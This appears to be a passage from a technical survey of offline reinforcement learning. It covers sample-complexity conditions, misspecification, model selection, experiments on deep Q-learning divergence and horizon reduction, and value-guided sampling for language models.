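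This split also shows a weakness in a common form of pessimism, in which the learner picks the plausible function with the lowest predicted return and acts greedily on it. Suppose one state has two actions, x and y, whose plausible values are (1, 0) or (0.49, 0.51). The second function predicts the lower return, so the learner takes y and loses 1 if the first function is correct. Taking x instead loses at most 0.02. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, the learner compares policies across all plausible models, which avoids such mistakes.

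They identify three conditions that limit D. The first is a suboptimality gap Δ, which gives D ≤ H²/(2λΔ²) + λE. The second, for continuous actions, is that the value falls off steadily as an action's features move away from those of the best action. The third is regularization, which penalizes the agent for departing from a reference policy, so that its behavior no longer jumps when two actions are nearly tied. With regularization, the number of samples grows as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁴ in earlier work.

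Completeness, a weight class that contains the optimal policy's density ratio, and low Bellman rank each control E, and each can be combined with any of the conditions on D. Low Bellman rank works only with unusual data. Each entry must contain two independent tuples from the same randomly chosen policy, and the chosen policies must cover the optimal one in the feature space that the rank condition provides. Liu and colleagues show that if either requirement is dropped, learning from a polynomial number of samples is impossible. The same techniques give the first analysis with function approximation of Conservative Q-Learning, a widely used method that lowers its value estimates for actions that are rare in the data.

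The table lists what a learner can do with a fixed dataset if its assumptions hold exactly.

| What F satisfies | What the data cover | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | every policy | order C log∣F∣/(ε²(1−γ)⁴) |
| Contains Q^π for every policy | every policy | at least order ∣S∣^(1/3) |
| Contains Q*, deterministic transitions | every policy | polynomial |
| Contains Q* | every possible transition | order C² log∣F∣/(ε⁴(1−γ)⁸) |
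| Contains Q*, with a weight class for all relevant policies | every policy | polynomial |
| Contains Q* and is complete | an optimal policy | at least order (1/ε) min{√∣S∣, 1/gap²} |
| Contains Q^π for every policy and is complete | an optimal policy | polynomial |
| Linear and complete | an optimal policy | polynomial |
| Contains Q*, and is complete or has a weight class, with a gap | an optimal policy | polynomial in the other quantities and 1/gap |

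The four-function class does not contain Q^π for every policy, because the policy that always takes z is worth 0 in group A and 1 in group B, so its Q-function differs between the groups. The example does not extend to complete linear classes for a related reason. A linear class that contains two of the four functions also contains their difference. If the two functions disagree about the trap, the largest value of this difference is 3 at s_A and 2 at s_B, so its backup also differs between the groups, and a complete linear class would have to contain that backup.

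### What misspecification costs under partial coverage

In *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Golowich and Moitra (2024) give a computationally efficient algorithm for the linear case that tolerates misspecification. Its policy does about as well as any policy that the data cover, with a loss from misspecification that scales with √ε_BE, where ε_BE is the inherent Bellman error. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on the square root. With full coverage or online access, the loss is proportional to ε_BE. For ε_BE = 0.0001, the square root is 0.01, a hundred times as large.

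A rough calculation shows where the square root can come from. Under partial coverage, the learner wants to evaluate particular policies, but a small ε_BE only guarantees that backups with a maximum are nearly linear. Suppose the agent adds random noise of size σ to a weight vector θ and acts greedily. To evaluate this policy, the learner needs the expected value of another linear function w·φ at the next state. Apart from the factor γ, this expected value is the rate at which the backup of θ·φ changes as θ moves in the direction w. The noise smooths this rate, so the learner can obtain it from differences between backups divided by σ. Each backup is within ε_BE of linear, so the result is within about ε_BE/σ of linear. The noise also lowers the policy's value by about σ. The sum ε_BE/σ + σ is smallest at σ = √ε_BE.

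If ε_BE = 0, the noise can be as small as we like. Under linear completeness, slightly noisy greedy policies therefore have linear Q-functions, which is most of what a pessimistic learner needs. A general class, such as the four functions above, does not have this property.

The shift from the data to the states a policy visits can also magnify a small misspecification. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy study this for ordinary regression in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the true function is zero, 1% of the data come from a region B, and the class contains two functions. One is 0.01 everywhere, and the other is 0.099 in B and 0 elsewhere. Their mean squared errors on the data are 0.0001 and 0.000098, so least squares picks the second. Under a policy that spends all its time in B, the second function has an error of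 0.099, while the first has an error of only 0.01. The coverage coefficient is 100, and the error is 9.9 times as large, which is nearly the square root of that coefficient. The factor √C on ε_BE in the bound for fitted Q-iteration comes from the same effect.

More data would not help, but Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy avoid the problem by comparing two candidates only on the inputs where they differ by more than about twice the misspecification level ε. In the example, the candidates differ by 0.01 outside B, so those inputs are ignored, and by 0.089 in B, where the first candidate is clearly better. In general, suppose f₀ is within ε of the truth everywhere. Wherever another candidate g differs from f₀ by more than 2ε, g is off by more than ε, so f₀ has the smaller error in every comparison, apart from noise. A candidate that does about as well as f₀ on those inputs is also close to the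 truth elsewhere, because there it is within 2ε of f₀. The factor √C then multiplies only the statistical error, which shrinks with more data. The method also removes the magnification when it is used for the regressions inside offline reinforcement learning. It still needs the backups to lie close to the class, and its threshold depends on ε.

### Choosing between two candidates

In practice, people train several networks with different sizes, learning rates or random seeds, and have to choose one without a simple held-out score. Foster and colleagues' lower bound applies directly to this choice, because their class contains only two functions, one of which is exactly Q*. Choosing between two given Q-functions can therefore take about as much data as the hardest case of learning one.

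Estimating the return of each candidate's greedy policy instead does not avoid the problem. Foster and colleagues show that evaluating the policy that takes action 2 is just as hard in their construction. Importance sampling needs complete trajectories, and the number it needs grows exponentially with the horizon.

A more common approach is to fit a regression to each candidate's backup and compare the estimated Bellman residuals. This requires less than completeness, because the regression class has to contain the backups of only a few functions. But those backups may be hard to learn. In a family 2 problem, the wrong candidate's backup takes one value at planted states and another at unplanted ones, and a regression can't learn that pattern unless the data include most of the states.

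Xie and Jiang also recommend BVFT for choosing among candidate networks, because comparing all pairs is too slow for training but easy for a handful of networks. BVFT needs one candidate to be close to Q*, which is reasonable because no selection method helps if all the candidates are bad. The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The guarantee still depends on the strong coverage condition, and Xie and Jiang describe a simple MDP where BVFT fails without it. They also show that BVFT works in a natural case that violates the condition, where the data come from the policy of interest, so the exact requirement lies somewhere between strong coverage and no coverage condition at all.

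A little fresh data can make the choice much easier. In the problem of Foster and colleagues, about fifty episodes with action 2 replace a dataset that would have to grow with the number of states. Morimura (2026), in *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation*, considers a similar situation, with a large log, a small sample from the policy being evaluated, and a value estimate that is probably biased. An existing method groups states by their predicted value and corrects each group with the logged data, so it can't fix errors that differ between states with the same prediction. Morimura trains a model of the error on the small sample, groups states by predicted error instead, and adds one correction per group to the original estimate. This reduced the error in a synthetic problem, a simulator of customer relations and three control tasks, even where the older method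 increased it. The correction needs neither a realizable nor a complete class, but it only evaluates a given policy.

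## What experiments with neural networks show

Large neural networks might avoid the worst cases of the theory because they can represent very complicated functions. When a network still learns a wrong Q-function, there are three main possible causes. The network may be too small to represent Q*, it may be able to represent Q* but not the Bellman backups it has to fit during training, or the data may lack important states. The agent performs badly in each case, so an experiment has to be designed to tell the causes apart.

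### Separating the causes in small problems

Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, used eight problems small enough to compute Q* exactly. They first fitted networks directly to Q* to measure how well each size of network can represent it. They then ran fitted Q-iteration with exact backups at every state and action, so no data were missing and any extra error had to come from learning through backups.

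Small networks had a large extra error, meaning that they could represent a much better approximation to Q* than the one they found. Large networks had little of this error, and only 0.9% of all runs diverged. The paper describes the extra error as roughly the inherent Bellman error, but it can be much larger than that, as it was for the class {0, 1}.

Networks trained with sampled backups instead of exact ones overfitted, but large networks still did better than small ones. Data spread widely over states and actions gave better results, even if the distribution changed quickly during training.

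Later work supports the finding about small networks. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) trained agents on simulated robot tasks with networks between 256 and 4,096 units wide. Alongside each main network they added a "passive" network, which was trained to fit the main network's regression targets but had no influence on them. When the main network was small, even a large passive network had high error on held-out transitions. But passive networks of width 512 or 1,024 fitted the targets quite well when the main network was 2,048 units wide. So a network of width 512 can fit good targets, but it doesn't produce them when it is the main network.

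This resembles the difference between realizability and completeness, though the experiment can't show that the backups lay outside the class. A small network may also generalize badly from limited data. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues think a small network ties the values of different states together, so fitting some targets worsens the fit to others. With small networks, larger batches (more transitions per training step) increased the held-out error because they moved the network more accurately towards bad targets.

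### Divergence is usually temporary

van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, looked for divergence in deep Q-networks (DQN) that learned to play 57 Atari games. They tried 336 settings per game with three runs each, about 57,000 runs in total. Rewards were between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in size. They called it "soft divergence" when an estimate did.

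No run diverged to infinity, but soft divergence was common. It occurred in 61% of runs with plain Q-learning, where estimates often rose above a million and then came back down. In the two-state example of divergence, the estimates likewise grow and then shrink to the correct value of zero if the learner can also adjust an offset to the features.

An n-step return adds up n observed rewards before it uses the learner's own estimate of the remaining value. Plain Q-learning diverged softly in 94% of runs with n = 1 but in only 21% with n = 10. Target networks also helped, as did double Q-learning, which picks the best next action with one network and evaluates it with another. Using two networks counteracts the tendency of a maximum over noisy estimates to be too high.

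Larger networks showed soft divergence more often than small ones (67% versus 53% of plain Q-learning runs), but they played better. Fu, Kumar and colleagues found instead that large networks were easier to train, and later work suggests that the design of the network matters. According to *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), adding parameters still often makes agents worse, but changes to the architecture and loss function can prevent this. When Fu, Rybkin and colleagues used regularized networks designed to be scaled up, held-out error fell steadily as the networks got wider.

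### A low Bellman error can hide a wrong value

In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) tested whether a small Bellman error implies an accurate value function. They evaluated fixed expert policies on five simulated robot tasks. Transitions and policies were deterministic, so the double-sampling problem did not arise. They compared minimizing the Bellman error directly with fitted Q-evaluation, which is fitted value iteration for a fixed policy.

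On the Humanoid task, with data from a very noisy version of the expert, direct minimization reached a mean squared Bellman error of 0.07, but its values were off by 63% of the average true value. Fitted Q-evaluation had a Bellman error of 484, but its values were off by 10%. Its values were also more accurate on all the other noisy datasets.

Missing data explain much of this. Because of the noise, the noisy datasets never contained the expert's exact actions, so the learner had to guess their values. Direct minimization can adjust these guesses until both sides of the Bellman equation agree. Its better error bound doesn't help here, because the bound requires data that cover the policy. With data from the expert itself, direct minimization was much more accurate, but it still wasn't the best method, despite its lower Bellman error.

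The Bellman error can still be useful for comparing similar runs. Fujimoto and colleagues found that it correlated strongly with value error when they compared value functions from a single algorithm using on-policy data. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues used the sampled Bellman error on held-out transitions to predict which batch sizes would work.

### A billion transitions

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested whether more data would solve hard offline problems. They used four simulated robot tasks from the OGBench benchmark, in which the agent must reach a given goal state. One task is to move several cubes in sequence, two are button puzzles, and one is to walk a humanoid through a giant maze. The datasets had up to a billion transitions, about a thousand times the usual size.

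None of four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the cubes. Performance often levelled off far below 100% as the data grew. Making one method's network up to 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks but didn't solve them. Missing data probably don't explain the failures, since the same methods solved versions of the tasks with fewer objects using data from the same script.

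One experiment isolated the effect of the horizon using a combination lock with 256 to 4,096 states in a row. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The data covered all states and actions evenly. In the longest lock, a DQN with one-step backups must pass value through about 4,096 backups, while a DQN with 64-step returns needs about 64. Q* is the same for both.

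The two learners fitted their own targets about equally well. But the one-step learner's estimates were much further from Q*, its errors grew with the distance from the goal, and its performance fell faster as the lock got longer. A larger network, a lower learning rate or slower target updates helped little or not at all.

Since the lock has at most 8,192 values to memorize, a large network could probably represent every backup. The likely cause is therefore imperfect training, which leaves a small error in each fit. The bound 2ε/(1−γ)² is the same whether ε comes from the function class or from training.

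The table lists what each comparison can reveal. The results are rarely conclusive for large tasks, where nobody knows Q*.

| Comparison | What a difference points to | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Network fitted to Q*, against Q* itself | class too small, or poor training | known Q* |
| Fitted Q-iteration with exact backups, against a direct fit to Q* | errors that arise through backups | known Q* and transitions |
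| Small against large main network, with the same passive network | poor targets rather than inability to fit them | a second network |
| One-step against multi-step backups, with full coverage | errors that accumulate over many backups | near-optimal data segments |
| Data from the target policy, against data from another policy | missing states or actions | fresh data |

Agents that collect their own data seem to scale better. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) fitted scaling laws for such agents, and Fu, Rybkin and colleagues extended them to network size. Their formula's predictions of how much data an agent would need were off by an average of 10% for the settings they had fitted and 18% for larger ones. One likely reason these agents scale better is that they visit the states they overrate and correct their estimates there, but the experiments also used different tasks.

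### Multi-step returns and their bias

Switching to n-step returns alone improved results on many of the large OGBench tasks. Park, Frans and colleagues also shortened the horizon over which the policy has to make decisions. Their method, SHARSA, proposes several subgoals n steps ahead, picks the one with the highest estimated value, and uses a policy trained to imitate the data to reach it. SHARSA and a close variant were the only methods with non-trivial results on all four tasks, though neither mastered them all.

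Multi-step returns shorten the horizon but can give wrong values. Suppose "go" leads to a state where action x gives a reward of 1 and action y gives 0, and the data contain x and y equally often. Ignoring discounting, a one-step backup correctly gives "go" a value of 1. A two-step return averages over the actions in the data and gives 1/2, however much data there are. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that shortening the horizon can make the optimal policy impossible to identify. In the example, the two-step sums would look the same if the reward were a coin flip that no action could influence.

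Action chunking avoids this bias by learning the value of a whole sequence of actions, as in *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025). "Go, then x" has value 1 and "go, then y" has value 0, so the learner can choose between them. With sequences of length h, errors accumulate by a factor of 1/(1−γ^h) instead of 1/(1−γ), according to *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026). For γ = 0.99 and h = 10, the factor is about 10.5 instead of 100.

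Chunking can also bias value estimates in the other direction, making them too high. Suppose "go" leads with equal probability to state L, where only action x earns a reward of 1, or to state R, where only action y does. If the data came from a policy that observed the state and always chose correctly, "go, then x" appears only with a reward of 1. An agent that commits to both actions in advance would get 1/2 on average.

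Li, Park and Levine (2025), in *Decoupled Q-Chunking*, prove guarantees under a condition that limits this bias. The condition is roughly that replaying the recorded actions without looking at the states leads to about the same outcomes as in the data. An agent can also take only the first action of its preferred sequence and then choose again, which would earn 1 in the example. Their method similarly learns values for long sequences but trains the policy to output only the beginning of one. It beat earlier methods on the six hardest OGBench environments.

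### Chains of logarithmic length

An n-step return divides the number of backups by n, so the number still grows in proportion to the horizon. For reaching goals in a deterministic environment, Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, replace this chain with a tree. If the shortest path from s to g takes d steps, the value is γ^d. If w lies on that path, then

V(s,g) = V(s,w) · V(w,g),

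and for any other w the product is at most V(s,g). The learner can therefore build the value of a long path from two halves, each half from two quarters, and so on. In the best case a path of 1,024 steps needs only 10 levels.

Choosing the best w from all states would favor those whose estimates happen to be too high, so Park, Oberai and colleagues consider only states that lie between s and g on a recorded trajectory, and they use a softened maximum. Earlier methods of this kind scored zero on most of the robot tasks. The new method did better than earlier ones on several tasks that take more than 1,000 steps.

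In *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, Jeon and Lee (2026) go further by always splitting segments at the midpoint, training on short segments before the long ones that depend on them, and dropping the maximum. These changes raised the best average score on the five hardest long-horizon OGBench tasks from 55 to 64.

The logarithmic depth applies only to recorded routes, which may be indirect. To find shortcuts that combine several trajectories, Jeon and Lee add an ordinary n-step objective, whose chain of backups still grows with the horizon. Removing either part lowers performance.

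### Language models guided by a learned value function

Errors can also accumulate after training, when an agent relies on imperfect values for a long series of choices. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies this in language models, which write a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The aim is to produce each response with probability proportional to its probability under a base model times a score τ for the finished response. If τ is 1 for valid responses and 0 for invalid ones, this means sampling only from the base model's valid responses.

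The value of a partial response is the average score of the base model's completions of it. Given exact values, the solution is to sample each next token with probability proportional to its base-model probability times the value of the extended response. In practice, developers train a network to predict the final scores of sampled completions. This is ordinary regression, without backups or a maximum, but the network's small errors can still add up as the response gets longer.

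Rohatgi and colleagues give an example with three letters a, b and c, all equally likely under the base model, where a response is valid if it contains no c. Suppose the learned value is too high by a fraction ε whenever the latest letter is a, and is otherwise exact. The sampler then picks a with probability (1+ε)/(2+ε) instead of 1/2. With ε = 0.1 this is 0.524, which hardly matters for one letter. Over 1,000 letters, the expected number of a's rises from 500 to 524, about 1.5 standard deviations, and the total variation distance from the correct distribution is about 0.55 out of 1. This distance is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event. For responses of length H, it grows in proportion to ε√H until it nears its maximum.

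The errors in this example are inconsistent with one another, because the value of a partial response should equal the average value of its extensions. If the learned values satisfy this equation exactly, they are the true values for some other score, and Rohatgi and colleagues show that errors then do not grow with length. Training a network by regression does not ensure that it satisfies the equation.

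The proposed remedy, VGB, lets the model delete tokens. At each step it leaves the response unchanged with probability 1/2. Otherwise it adds a token or deletes the last one. The weight for adding a token is its base-model probability times the learned value of the extended response, and the weight for deleting is the learned value of the current response.

Partial responses form a tree in which each branch has a weight equal to the base-model probability of the longer response times its learned value. At each step, VGB moves along a branch with probability proportional to its weight. In the long run, this walk visits each point in proportion to the total weight of the branches that meet there. A finished response has only one branch, and if the true score is available at the end, that branch's weight is the response's base-model probability times its score. VGB therefore produces finished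 responses in exactly the right proportions, and errors in the values of partial responses only affect how long this takes.

If every value estimate is within a factor of 1+ε of the true value, VGB needs about H² steps per attempt, up to logarithmic factors and a power of 1+ε. An attempt may end on an unfinished response, so getting a finished one can take on the order of H attempts, or H³ steps in total. A small modification reduces the total to about H² steps, while ordinary sampling takes H.

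Regression does not guarantee errors this uniform. Under a weaker condition, that the ratios between learned and true values are close to 1 on average over the desired responses, VGB still gives most desired responses at least a fraction of order 1/H of their correct probability. But a bound on the absolute size of the errors is not enough for any efficient algorithm.

To save time, the researchers stopped the walk at the first finished response, which can distort the proportions. With trained value functions on the three-letter task, VGB's distribution was closer to the correct one than that of ordinary value-guided sampling, and its advantage grew with length. The researchers also trained a small language model on sequences of balanced brackets and had it complete an unusual opening. No setting of two common alternatives beat VGB in both accuracy and variety.

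The results were less clear for a language model with half a billion parameters that wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB's error in the distribution of test-case lengths was 70, compared with 92 for ordinary value-guided sampling, with standard errors of 8 and 7. The two methods were about equal in the types of test cases and in the share of distinct ones.
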